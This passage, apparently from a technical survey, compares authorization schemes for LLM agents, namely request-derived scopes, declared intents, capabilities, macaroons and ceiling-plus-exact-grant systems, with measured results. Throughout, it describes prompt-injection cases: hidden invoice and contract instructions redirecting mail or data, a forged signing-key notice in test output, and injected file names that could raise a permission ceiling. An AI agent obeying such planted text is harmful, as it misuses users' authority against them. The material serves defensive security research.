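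"Blocked" in these results means that the service asked the user for permission, because PAuth never refuses a call outright. The tests show that PAuth would ask the user about all 634 calls, but they don't measure how often a user would approve one by mistake.

A perfect score is also less surprising because, once the slice is right, a changed amount can't equal the amount the service computes. The uncertain step is translating English into code. GPT-4.1 did this in the main runs, and three other models also produced correct code on the subsets the researchers gave them. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks were favorable, since most were clear and self-contained.

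Two of them inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but one slice printed in the paper looks odd. The user has moved and wants to redirect her standing rent payment to a new landlord, but the slice searches for a scheduled payment that already goes to the new landlord's account. A payment still addressed to the old landlord wouldn't match, so the bank would have to ask the user. That failure is safe, and Sharma and colleagues argue that most translation errors would be too. PAuth blocks everything a rule doesn't permit, so a faulty rule endangers the user only if it matches the values in a bad call.

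This argument is persuasive for random slips but weaker for ambiguous requests, because the agent and the translating model might misread a sentence in the same way. The same banking task asks the agent to refund $10 that the user just received from a friend. The slice selects the sender of the first matching $10 payment in the user's recent transactions. If two people had each sent the user $10, the bank could approve a refund to the wrong one.

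PAuth saves users a good deal of checking, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model. Each service does its own translation, so the total cost grows with the number of services.

### What PAuth assumes

Sharma and colleagues assume that the task is unambiguous and treat ambiguity as a separate problem. This is reasonable, since OAuth's scopes are too broad even for a clear request. But people often write vague requests, and PAuth resolves them by bringing the agent back into the process of defining the task. Suppose the user wants to email the third address in her contacts file. The agent can look up the address, insert it into the task text with highlighting, and ask her to sign the new version. A compromised agent could insert the attacker's address instead. PAuth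 relies on the user to notice, and the researchers explicitly assume that she reviews every task carefully.

The services also have to receive the text of the task. Both banks get the full request, and in the shopping example the store receives the user's $80 limit. A store that knew the limit before quoting a price might take advantage of it. Sharma and colleagues accept the loss of privacy because a service that hasn't received the request can't compare a call with it and would have to trust the agent's account of it.

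PAuth is strongest when values come from services in a structured form. In the invoice task, however, a language model has to read the invoices to find the amounts. PAuth represents the output of such a step with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the mail service would ask the user to approve the message to Dana. The user could then spot a wrong total, but only by checking it herself.

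Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but those that don't adopt it perform no PAuth checks. The researchers suggest that highly sensitive sites install it directly. For other sites, an organization could run an intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and checks each call before passing it on, but the user would have to trust that intermediary.

### When the agent declares its own task

Conseca and PAuth both start from the user's request. In another version of intent-based access, the agent declares what it is doing and receives access to match. Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, an article published by the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, describes the design as a series of checks on each request:

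- whether the agent has declared a task in a form that the system can verify cryptographically
- whether its actions so far fit the normal pattern for that task
- whether the permission goes beyond what the task needs

The agent carries a certificate that names the task and expires within minutes. If the agent's behavior departs from the pattern, the system revokes its access. This certificate differs from Zhu and Wang's "intent certificate", which is a server's record of limits derived from the user's request.

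It is reasonable to ask the agent to state the intent, because it may know much more about the work than the user's instruction contains, especially several hours into a long job. In *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an early draft of an authorization protocol for agents, the agent proposes its task in ordinary prose because it doesn't yet know which resources or scopes it will need. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a later draft posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, adds a server that represents the user. This server gives a person or an AI system the proposal, the history and the agent's justification as context for judging each request.

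Banerjee supports the design with consulting experience and gives no measurements. In the main example, a retailer's agent could read transaction records and write to a staging ledger. It combined the two permissions in a way that disrupted the company's accounts and attracted regulators' attention. A declared task of "reconcile the ledger" would presumably have covered both permissions, so the declaration alone wouldn't have helped. Monitoring the sequence of actions might have, but Banerjee doesn't report how often such monitoring misses problems or raises false alarms. Banerjee also reports that short-lived, narrow credentials confined damage to a single task, a benefit that doesn't depend on the agent writing the declaration.

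In *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, Auth0, which sells authorization software, proposes a design between stating intent and naming exact permissions. Before the work begins, a language model selects the tools a request needs. For "schedule a meeting with the design team", it selects only the function that creates calendar events. The application records that permission, checks it before each call and deletes it when the task ends. In the sample code, however, the check doesn't specify which task the call belongs to, so an agent with two tasks open could use the tools from one while working on the other.

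Auth0 concedes that nobody has solved how to translate requests into permissions. A request to schedule a meeting, for example, may or may not include booking a room or posting to Slack. Auth0 also warns that injected text could lead the agent to claim a wider task, but argues that the check before each call provides the security boundary however the permissions were derived. That holds only if the injection arrives after the application has recorded the permissions. If an injected instruction to export the customer list reaches the planning model before then, the model may include the export tool in the permissions, and the check would allow the export.

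Signing the declaration doesn't fix this. A valid signature proves that someone with the agent's key signed those words and that nobody has changed them since. If a trusted issuer put the task in the agent's certificate, the certificate also proves that the issuer accepted the description. Signatures are useful for audit logs and prevent a program without the key from making declarations in the agent's name.

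A signature doesn't prove that the declaration is true or that it matches what the user wanted. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a specification for signed digital credentials, includes the same caveat that a credential can be verified even if its claims are false. *AI Identity* (2026) considers secure hardware that confirms which code is running, but that doesn't help either. An agent under prompt injection may be running exactly the code its operator installed, so it would pass the hardware check and could sign a statement of the attacker's purpose with a valid key.

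Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who passed authority to whom separately from where the content behind an action came from. A signature helps track the authority. If the invoice agent declares that it needs to forward last year's mail, the signature shows which agent made the request, but not whether the idea came from the user or from an invoice.

How much a user's signature can prove depends on what she signs. An IETF draft on agent operation authorization describes a token that "cryptographically verifies user intent", but the agent's proposal is a structured list of operations that leaves out the user's original words. The token can show that someone authorized those operations, but nobody can use the proposal to check whether they match what she first asked for. In PAuth, the user signs the request itself, so each service can compare the agent's calls with her own words, although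 the signed request may also include words the agent inserted before she signed.

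## Authority that arrives with the object: the capability-security view

When a user signs her own words, as in PAuth, the words only describe the things she has in mind. Something still has to work out which Dana she means and decide whether the agent may write to that address. Exact requests also split the job, with a `gmail.send` token granting the right to send and the agent filling in the address. Capability-security researchers think separating these steps is a mistake. They would give the agent a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. An agent holding a capability to write to Dana needs no general permission to send mail, and it can't use that capability to write to anyone else.

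### Hardy's compiler

The argument goes back to an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, an article from 1988, describes what happened about eleven years earlier:

1. Tymshare kept a Fortran compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Hardy's team wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
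3. The same directory contained Tymshare's billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
4. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The operating system found the license and agreed, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

The user had no right to write to the billing file, and the compiler had that right only as a side effect of a license meant for statistics. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which one it was using.

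The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse all files in SYSX, because some users might have good reason to send output there. A rule against `(SYSX)BILL` would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two authorities. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

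Another fix is to let a program do only what both it and its caller are allowed to do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents, limiting each one to the authority that everyone in its chain of delegation shares. This rule would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, since users had no right to write to that file either. An agent that has to keep an audit log its user can't edit would have the same problem.

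*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. When the compiler requested a file by name, its license applied because of which program made the request, without the compiler choosing to use it.

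The accident was also possible only because the name and the authority came from different places. The user supplied the name, Tymshare supplied the authority, and the operating system combined them. Capability researchers conclude that the two should always be passed together. The security company Semgrep gives the rule as "Don't Separate Designation from Authority" in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). Under Hardy's solution, Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user passes in a capability for the debugging file. The compiler uses each capability only for its intended purpose and never handles a file name. The user can't pass in a capability for the billing file because she doesn't have one.

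An agent with a `gmail.send` token is in much the same position as the compiler. If it emails a stranger's address from a hostile invoice, it uses the user's authority to send to an address the attacker chose. A scope derived from the user's request would block that address, but the agent would still write addresses as text, and the enforcer would have to compare them with a list.

### Obtaining, passing on and weakening authority

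Capabilities are older than Hardy's story. In 1966, when computers were starting to run many users' programs at once, researchers at MIT proposed giving each computation its own list of them. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. Programs referred to objects by their position in the list, so they couldn't refer to anything that wasn't on it. One purpose was to test faulty programs safely. A debugger could start such a program with a separate list, copy in only the capabilities it needed, and weaken some of them, for instance by letting the program run a block of code but not change it.

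In the object-capability model, which Miller and colleagues regard as the true form of capability security, capabilities are references between running pieces of software. A component can have a reference from the start, get one by creating the object, or receive one from another component. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice needs references to both of them. This makes it possible to isolate untrusted code. If nothing inside a group of components has a reference to anything outside it, the group can't pass authority out, however badly its members behave.

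Alice can give Bob access to Carol and later revoke it by using a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol. She can't take back Bob's reference to the forwarder, but once she switches the forwarder off, neither Bob nor anyone he shared the reference with can use it to reach Carol. Critics used to say that capabilities couldn't be revoked. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the "proofs" of this considered only who holds access to what, and left out what the objects in between can do.

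Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of the authority one holds, never a stronger one. A program with full access to a filesystem can wrap it in an object that only reads files in one folder, and hand over the wrapper. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, define attenuation for agents that delegate work to other agents. Each grant has a purpose, a set *L* of labels for the data it covers, a set *O* of operations, a set *S* of destinations, and a number *d* that limits further delegation. A parent grant *p* can produce a child grant *c* only if

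*L*_c ⊆ *L*_p, *O*_c ⊆ *O*_p, *S*_c ⊆ *S*_p and *d*_c < *d*_p,

and the child's purpose falls within the parent's. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent delegates the formatting to a worker whose only permitted destination is the reply to the user. A clause hidden in the contract tells the worker to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. DelegateGuard blocks this because the address isn't in *S*_c, and the worker can't get around it by creating a helper with wider access. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working, including that of a worker that wakes up late.

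Some systems allow less narrowing than this. In AGENTCAP, a system Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a delegated token must keep its parent's action and resource. Only its lifetime, number of calls and remaining delegation depth can shrink. An agent with access to a folder therefore couldn't give a helper access to just one file in it.

Even a careful capability system can contain a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues imagine someone at a locked door who tries every key on the ring until one works. Because that person is no longer using each key for its intended purpose, a visitor can exploit them by pointing to the right door. Software has the same flaw if it searches an agent's capabilities for any that would let a call through.

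### Macaroons

Programs on the internet usually have to send authority to each other as strings of characters. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, are tokens whose authority a holder can restrict without asking the service that issued them. They rely on HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or work out the key from the code.

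Suppose a mail service has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. It computes the first signature, and each restriction *c*ᵢ, called a caveat, produces a new one:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The macaroon contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest signature. For the invoice task, the user's software could take a macaroon for her whole mailbox and add:

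- `operation = read`
- `message in {4417, 4431, 4502}`
- `time < 18:00`

The mail service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and checks that the final signature matches and every caveat holds. To let a helper read one invoice, the agent adds `message = 4431` and computes the next signature itself. The helper can't remove that caveat, because it would need the previous signature and can't recover it from the new one. Adding `message = 9999` wouldn't help either, since no message can satisfy both caveats.

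Macaroons are closer to keys than to object references. They are bearer tokens, like most OAuth tokens, and the sender doesn't need a reference to the recipient to pass one on. Their caveats also name objects in ordinary text. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an older system of signed certificates, where a name can become separated from its authority because the certificate contains the name in plain text. To follow Hardy's rule, the mail service should take the message number from the macaroon. If the agent supplies the number separately and the service only checks that the macaroon covers it, the service is again comparing names with permissions.

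### What AI writers mean by "capability"

In AI research, "capability" usually means something a model is able to do. Writing on agent security often uses it for a listed permission, as in Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gates". Operating systems use the word similarly in "POSIX capabilities", a fixed set of flags. For example, `CAP_CHOWN` lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. Miller and colleagues understandably don't accept these flags as capabilities in their sense, since `CAP_CHOWN` doesn't refer to any particular file.

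AGENTCAP is closer to the original meaning. Its signed tokens each cover an action, a resource and a purpose from an approved list. But in its sample banking policy, the resource is `bank_account/transfers`, and the recipient of a payment remains an argument that the model writes. The system therefore needs to check separately where the recipient came from, a step Hardy's compiler wouldn't have needed. It sensibly rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted material, such as a retrieved document, and accepts one that also appears in the user's instructions.

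Semgrep's own proposal departs from the rule in its title section. An agent requests a grant called `fs:read`, states a purpose, and limits the request to a folder of quarterly reports. When it reads a file, its call contains a path and, separately, the capability's identifier, and the server checks one against the other. The request is exact, with a narrow scope and a short lifetime. Semgrep set out to solve the problem of agents holding every permission from every service they connect to, and its proposal would still be a big improvement on that.

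### Choosing a file as the grant

Hardy's solution requires the user to hand the compiler a capability. Ordinary users do something similar when they open a file. Suppose a photo editor has no access to the disk. When the user clicks "Open", a trusted part of the operating system shows her the files, she picks one, and the system gives the editor a reference to that file alone. The trusted part, which capability researchers call a powerbox, holds the broad authority that the editor would otherwise need.

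The user has to choose a file anyway, and the system treats her choice as the grant, so she answers no security question. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro contrast this kind of design with systems that add authority piece by piece through "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". They argue that a program needs the right amount of authority at the right time, which means allocating it while the program runs.

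Franziska Roesner and colleagues extended the approach to cameras, location and other resources in 2012, calling it user-driven access control. Apps include buttons that the operating system controls. The user clicks the camera button to give the app the camera for that use, and the app can't click the button itself.

For the invoice task, a powerbox would show the user her mail and contacts. She would select four messages and then Dana, and the agent would receive something like this:

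```
invoices = [m1, m2, m3, m4]   # each one offers read()
dana                          # offers send(text), once
```

The `send` function has no field for a recipient. The user has already selected which Dana and which invoices she means, so no deriver has to guess. A hidden instruction to forward last year's mail to a stranger would fail, because the agent has no reference to the mail or the stranger.

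What the agent tells Dana is still unprotected, and Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If a monitor ignores the content and length of messages, it can't allow one message to a destination without also allowing one that contains secrets. Anyone who can see that destination can then read them. Because capabilities control where information can go, the choice of destination matters a great deal. In a set of tests with a small open model, DelegateGuard cut the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9. All nine were code reviews, in which the worker's job was to post a comment that outsiders could see.

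### A model that writes text

Capabilities have to be unforgeable, but a language model can write any text. Putting a macaroon into the model's context doesn't solve this, because a hostile document could cause the model to output the macaroon somewhere an attacker can read it and then use it.

Capability designers recommend keeping the references outside the model. The model writes a label such as `dana`, and the software that runs its calls looks the label up in a table for that session. Learning the label doesn't help an attacker, and if the model invents a label that isn't in the table, it has no effect. The 1966 design worked the same way, but with positions in a list instead of labels.

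*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a version of this approach for coding agents. It gives the model opaque handles that work only for one task and one period of access. In another version, Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, the agent writes code that runs in a sandbox and can reach only the tools the developer provides. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) explains that the program that launches a Cloudflare sandbox puts references to other services into an object called `env` and can supervise what passes through them.

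Capabilities deal well with forgery but less well with confusion. If an agent holds references to both Dana and the user's employer, a hostile invoice might cause it to send the total to the employer. Both references are genuine, but the agent has used the wrong one. Miller and colleagues say that a program acting for several parties must keep track of what each authority is for. This is hard for a model that reads its instructions and an attacker's text in the same context. The practical response is to give each task its own agent with few references, which reduces the number of ways to misuse them.

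Some tasks also begin with text rather than a reference. If the user asks her agent to pay an invoice, the account number may appear only on the invoice. Somebody has to turn that number into a reference, and if the agent can do that freely, the protection is gone. A capability designer would have the user choose the supplier from a list of known payees. For a new supplier, the user would have to check the number herself, as with any other design.

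### Needs that appear partway through

A user picks a photo before editing it, but an agent often learns what it needs only after it has started work. Capability systems can handle this by granting access as the work proceeds. *The Instagram Hack Was an AI Confinement Failure* describes work by the Endo project in which an agent can first write to one designated file, then view a directory, and then summarize files on a remote machine without knowing they are remote.

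Santos-Grueiro follows one such task, in which a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. The agent starts with one source file, a test for that file and the command that runs the test. Partway through, it asks for a second source file, which the task's written contract lists as available on request. PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles, and the agent's next attempt to use one fails. The agent also asks for packaging notes but never gets them, because no rule in the contract covers them.

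Cancelling access seems to matter. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. When the agent tried to reuse access after the need had passed, PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other system allowed all ten. In a further test covering four episodes, the agent was shown more options without any change in what it could do, and the number of proposals PORTICO blocked rose from 67 to 84. These are small tests under controlled conditions, but the first result follows from the design and should hold elsewhere.

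The contract is harder to generalize. The agent's request can activate a rule in the contract but can't create one, so someone has to anticipate the second file. This is plausible for software projects because their structure is fairly predictable. For an open-ended request such as "find out why our supplier costs went up", nobody could list the relevant files in advance. The system would have to ask the user each time or give the agent a broader object to start with, such as a folder.

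### Choosing every object by hand

People use agents to save work, but selecting the objects an agent may use adds some back. A user can pick out four invoices in a few seconds. If there were four hundred, finding them would be most of the job, and having the agent add them up would save her little effort. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, identifies keeping this burden low as one of the field's main concerns.

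Advocates can reply that the user could select a larger object, such as a mail folder called "Suppliers", once and let the agent read whatever arrives there. That removes most of the effort, but the agent may then read supplier contracts as well as invoices, so the grant is again wider than the task. A trusted search tool could instead return references only to messages that match certain senders and dates, but someone would then have to turn "this month's supplier invoices" into search terms, which is the same work the deriver does.

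The reply works much better for destinations than for reading. Most tasks send mail or money to only a few places, the user generally knows them beforehand, and a mistake can be impossible to undo. Asking her to pick Dana from a list takes almost no effort and prevents the agent from choosing the address itself. There is more material to read, it is harder to identify in advance, and reading too much does limited harm if the agent has nowhere to send what it reads.

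Capabilities also don't determine what the first grant should contain. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component called an adapter converts the user's authorization into the initial grant, which the prototype does with templates. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when the adapter grants too much. With minimal grants, none of their 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one unnecessary web address to the list of destinations, 30 succeeded, although the monitor was working as before. A powerbox avoids this problem when the user chooses carefully, but for larger tasks something has to choose on her behalf. Hybrid designs such as CapScope take an upper limit from her request and let the agent ask for exact grants within it.

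## Combining the two: a ceiling from the user's request, exact grants beneath it

The user makes the request before the agent has read anything, so no invoice or web page can have influenced it. But the request seldom names particular messages, files or commands. The agent finds out which ones it needs as it works, and by then it may have read hostile text. Hybrid designs therefore use the user's request to set a ceiling, the most authority the agent can obtain during the task. The agent then requests exact permissions and receives only those that fall below the ceiling.

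For the invoice task, the ceiling might allow the agent to read messages received this month and send one message to Dana. After looking through the subject lines, the agent requests and gets permission to read messages 4417, 4431 and 4502, which the ceiling didn't have to list in advance. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to request last year's mail, the system drops that request because it is outside the ceiling, so nobody has to work out whether an attacker tricked the agent.

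### The narrowing rule

An organization usually has a standing policy on what its agents may ever do, such as the scopes in their tokens. A ceiling derived from one request must not add to that policy. Zhu and Wang write the rule as

*P*_session(*u*) ⪯ *P*_static(*a*)

where *u* is the user's request, *a* is the application the agent belongs to, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". Exact grants extend the rule by one step. If *S*, *C* and *G* are the sets of calls that the standing policy, the ceiling and the agent's current grant allow, then *G* ⊆ *C* ⊆ *S*.

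The enforcer requires every call to pass all the layers, so the ceiling never replaces the standing policy. Suppose the user asks for a summary of this month's records and the deriver wrongly adds deletion to the ceiling. If the standing policy forbids deletion, the agent still can't delete anything. But if the deriver wrongly adds bulk export and the standing policy allows exports for other work, the agent can export everything. Zhu and Wang guarantee that the agent stays within the standing policy however badly the deriver performs. They guarantee that it stays within the user's request only if the deriver interprets the request correctly and the system doesn't underestimate what each call will do.

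Some requests need more than one ceiling. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", Zhu and Wang would first allow the agent only to read, then allow it to delete a particular record once the user has picked it. A single ceiling for the whole job would have to permit deletion before the user had picked a record.

### CapScope's three rules

CapScope, the system Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, follows this pattern. Each permission is a pair (*e*, φ) of an effect and a test on the arguments. The tests are deliberately simple, checking whether a file is in a given directory for reads and writes, and checking the opening words for commands.

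The **mint** rule creates the ceiling. Before the agent opens any file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the whole task will need, based on the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. Host code (ordinary software outside the model) validates the prediction, turns it into permissions and stores them where the agent can't change them. After that, only the user can add to the ceiling, by approving extra permissions one at a time.

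The **derive** rule handles exact requests. When the main agent delegates a subtask to a sub-agent, it names the permissions the sub-agent should have. If *R* is the requested set and *D* is the ceiling, the sub-agent receives

*G* = {*c*′ ∈ *R* : *c*′ ⪯ *c* for some *c* ∈ *D*}

Here *c*′ ⪯ *c* means that both permissions have the same effect and that *c* accepts any arguments that *c*′ accepts. Under a ceiling that allows writing in `src/`, a request for permission to write `src/parser.py` succeeds, but the host drops a request for permission to write anywhere in the project. The host also adds permissions that the sub-agent's role plainly requires but the main agent omitted, and these must pass the same filter.

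The **invoke** rule lets a call run only if the calling agent has a permission that covers it. The host checks every part of a compound command separately, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't extend to `pytest && curl`.

The forged notice about a signing key, described earlier, shows why the ceiling isn't enough. To repair the failing tests, the agents together need to read the project, edit files in `src/` and run the tests, so the ceiling allows all three. The main agent gives one sub-agent, the runner, permission to read and run the tests, and gives another, the patcher, permission to edit. The runner sees the notice in the test output and tries to write the attacker's key to `src/auth/keys.py`. The ceiling allows this write because the file is inside `src/`, but CapScope blocks it because the runner has no permission to write.

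### Three hundred repairs under attack

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug and a failing test. They placed a malicious instruction in one of five locations: the README, an instruction file that loads automatically, a skill file, a comment in the source code, or the test output. The instruction told the agent to run a utility in the project or write to a project file, which could be reasonable in other work but wasn't part of the repair. The same team of four agents, all running qwen3.5-flash, attempted each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs.

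| Rules | Injected action executed | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| Policy written for the task, shared by all four agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference, because it covered familiar dangers such as `sudo` and password files, while the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. The shared policy is roughly a ceiling with no exact grants beneath it. It prevented some attacks, but most of the improvement came with separate permissions for each agent. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the permission check stopped nearly all of those actions.

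CapScope failed seven repairs. Two failed because the preflight prediction left out permission to edit the source code, which made the ceiling too low. In two others, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The remaining three had working code at the end but ran out of time. Refusals probably account for some of the extra time, since the model often repeated an injected call after CapScope blocked it.

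These are small repairs with one fairly weak model, so the exact rates won't apply to other work. The ordering should hold up better, because a policy shared by all the agents has to give the runner whatever access the patcher needs.

### What CapScope leaves open

All three successful attacks came through the instruction file that loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to two causes. Sometimes a grant was wider than the subtask needed, such as a whole directory instead of one file. Other times the injected text influenced how the main agent described the subtask, so the sub-agent received the permission the attacker wanted. The ceiling limits what an attacker can gain this way, but an agent that asks for the wrong thing can still get any permission below it.

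IntentCap, the system in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, narrows this gap by controlling where each part of an exact request comes from. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the result in a named code repository. An untrusted model proposes the grant, but the repository name must be copied from what the user supplied. Text from a PDF can go in the body of the report but can't determine its destination. When the researchers treated all sources as equally trusted, the checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. They replayed recorded actions and have not yet tested live attacks from start to finish.

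CapScope also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately holds. A hostile comment in the file the patcher is editing can lead it to insert a backdoor there. Permission to run the tests also allows running the project's own code, which `pytest` executes and which can do anything the machine allows. Search commands such as `grep` can read files outside an agent's permitted directories. Bouras and colleagues recommend running the commands in a sandbox and say that CapScope doesn't keep data confidential.

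File names are a more awkward weakness, because the model call that predicts the ceiling reads them and anyone who can contribute to a project can choose one. An instruction hidden in a file name could raise the ceiling itself before it is frozen, whereas text inside a file can only affect what happens beneath it. The experiment didn't include such attacks. Replacing unusual names with neutral labels before the call would help, but it would also remove some information about the project.

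### An intent declared when the session starts

Muruaga avoids predicting the ceiling by having whoever starts the session declare it. Infrastructure outside the model signs the declaration together with the agent's other limits, and each delegation can only narrow those limits.

The declaration can't widen the session's scope, but it can lift a ban on combining actions. Muruaga's design bans combinations such as reading data and then sending it outside the company, unless the declared intent explicitly authorizes both actions. The invoice task would need this exception if Dana works at another firm, and the protection would then depend on the declaration naming her address as the only permitted destination. The exception is fixed before the session begins, so an injected instruction can't create one.

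To test the limits separately from the model's judgment, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into AgentDojo tasks, as if the model had already given in. Checking calls against the declared intent cut the success rate of attacks that delete things from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that tamper with things, such as calendars, from 90.5% to 12.1%. In 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded across all categories, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For example, permission to create the user's calendar event also lets the attacker create one. Finer exact grants could catch some of these attacks, but Muruaga leaves checks on individual arguments to other systems.

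The full set of checks also lowered the task completion rate, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval of high-impact actions and by 13.9 points when it simulated denial. An operator can find gaps in a declaration before it blocks real work by running the system in a mode that only records violations, but the ceiling provides no protection during that time.

### A policy the user corrects

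South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, put a person between the sentence and the ceiling. They distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a particular folder. Tasks are hard to list, while ordinary software can enforce limits on resources reliably, so they would use resource limits as the foundation and treat instructions about tasks as guidance. Their example has three steps:

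1. The user writes that the agent may read and write directories about "projectAlpha" but must stay out of the financial folders.
2. A language model turns this into formal rules that list the project's resources and deny access to `financials2023`.
3. The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and finalizes them.

The user can then sign a delegation token that identifies her and the agent and states the limits, so an outside service can check what she authorized. When one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent can translate the request into exact permissions. An accounting agent might reply that it understands the request as read-only access to two columns of a transactions dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that. This leaves the translation to the party that knows what the data contains, but the user then has to trust that party to enforce the permissions.

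South and colleagues don't measure how often the translation is right. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle errors, that long policies are harder to check, and that an attacker could target the translating model. A correct policy can also go out of date. If the rules allow everything else under `projectAlpha` and someone later adds a folder called `financials2024`, the agent will be able to open it, even though the user's sentence excluded it.

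### A ceiling set too low or too high

Critics can object that a combined design inherits the errors of both its parts. The agent can't finish the job if the ceiling is too low, however precisely it asks, and it can request and receive more access than it needs if the ceiling is too high.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) supports the objection. It tests a system that grants a permission only if the employee's department may use it and a small language model predicts that the task needs it. On 100 office tasks, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the access an unrestricted agent would have, weighted by risk. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 23 of the tasks lost a permission they needed. The department limits caused two of those losses and removed nothing else that the model hadn't already removed.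 Changing how confident the model had to be only traded lost permissions for unneeded ones, or the reverse. No setting both kept such losses below 10% of tasks and reached a precision of at least 0.90, the standard Noyan had set in advance.

Noyan's system, however, grants the agent every predicted permission at the start, so any unnecessary ones are immediately available. A ceiling can be more generous when there are exact grants beneath it. In the example of the forged notice, CapScope's ceiling covers the signing-key file, which doesn't need to be changed for the repair, but the separate grants still keep the runner from writing to it. This favors a somewhat high ceiling, especially for reading, but a tight one for actions that send data or money out.

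Another remedy is to fix the form of a permission in advance and fill in the details later. *Trident* (2026) describes a system of the same name, with an example in which a manager forwards a caterer's email and the user asks the agent to pay the invoice and deal with whatever else the email requests. Nobody can name the payee before the agent learns who the caterer is. An administrator therefore writes a template in advance, which permits one payment of up to $5,000 to account θ, provided θ comes from the company's own vendor records. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a program checks that

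*A*(*R*(θ)) ⊆ *A*(*P*_ceil) ⊆ *A*(*P*_root) for every permitted θ

where *R*(θ) is the completed template, *P*_ceil is the ceiling, *P*_root is the standing policy and *A* gives the set of calls each one allows. Once the agent has looked up the caterer, the system fills in the account from the vendor record. If the email contains a line saying that the bank details have changed, the new account can't fill the slot, because it came from the email. The amount does come from the email, so only the $5,000 cap protects the user from an inflated bill.

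Trident also allows exceptions when the ceiling is too low. If a call exceeds the task's limits but stays within the standing policy, the user can approve that exact call once. Trident approves it automatically if all its inputs came from trusted sources. It refuses any call outside the standing policy without asking the user, so a tired or careless user can't approve a payment to an unknown account.

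The Trident paper tests this on 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend on what an email or document says. With four models, the system completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack and asked for approval about once per task. Most of those requests were for legitimate actions, so the limits set at the start were often too low, though the user usually had to answer only one question. If the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded if she rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, but it is optimistic to assume she would.

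*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the limits change as the agent works. After each tool result, a language model can propose a new policy, and a program proves whether it allows anything the old one didn't. Narrower policies take effect automatically, and wider ones need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval, and the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the system approved every update. But the plan for most AgentDojo tasks doesn't depend on what the agent reads. On the 45 tasks in *Trident*, where the malicious text is in the material the agent must act on, 7.0% to 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded when every update was approved.

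The model that proposes Progent's updates reads the same hostile text as the agent, so an attacker can use that text to get the limits loosened. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues for a stricter rule, under which events during a task may change the agent's current permissions but never the boundary the user set. That seems right for most work. If the boundary is too narrow, the user can widen it, but she should base the change on her own request rather than on a policy written after the agent has read the attacker's email.

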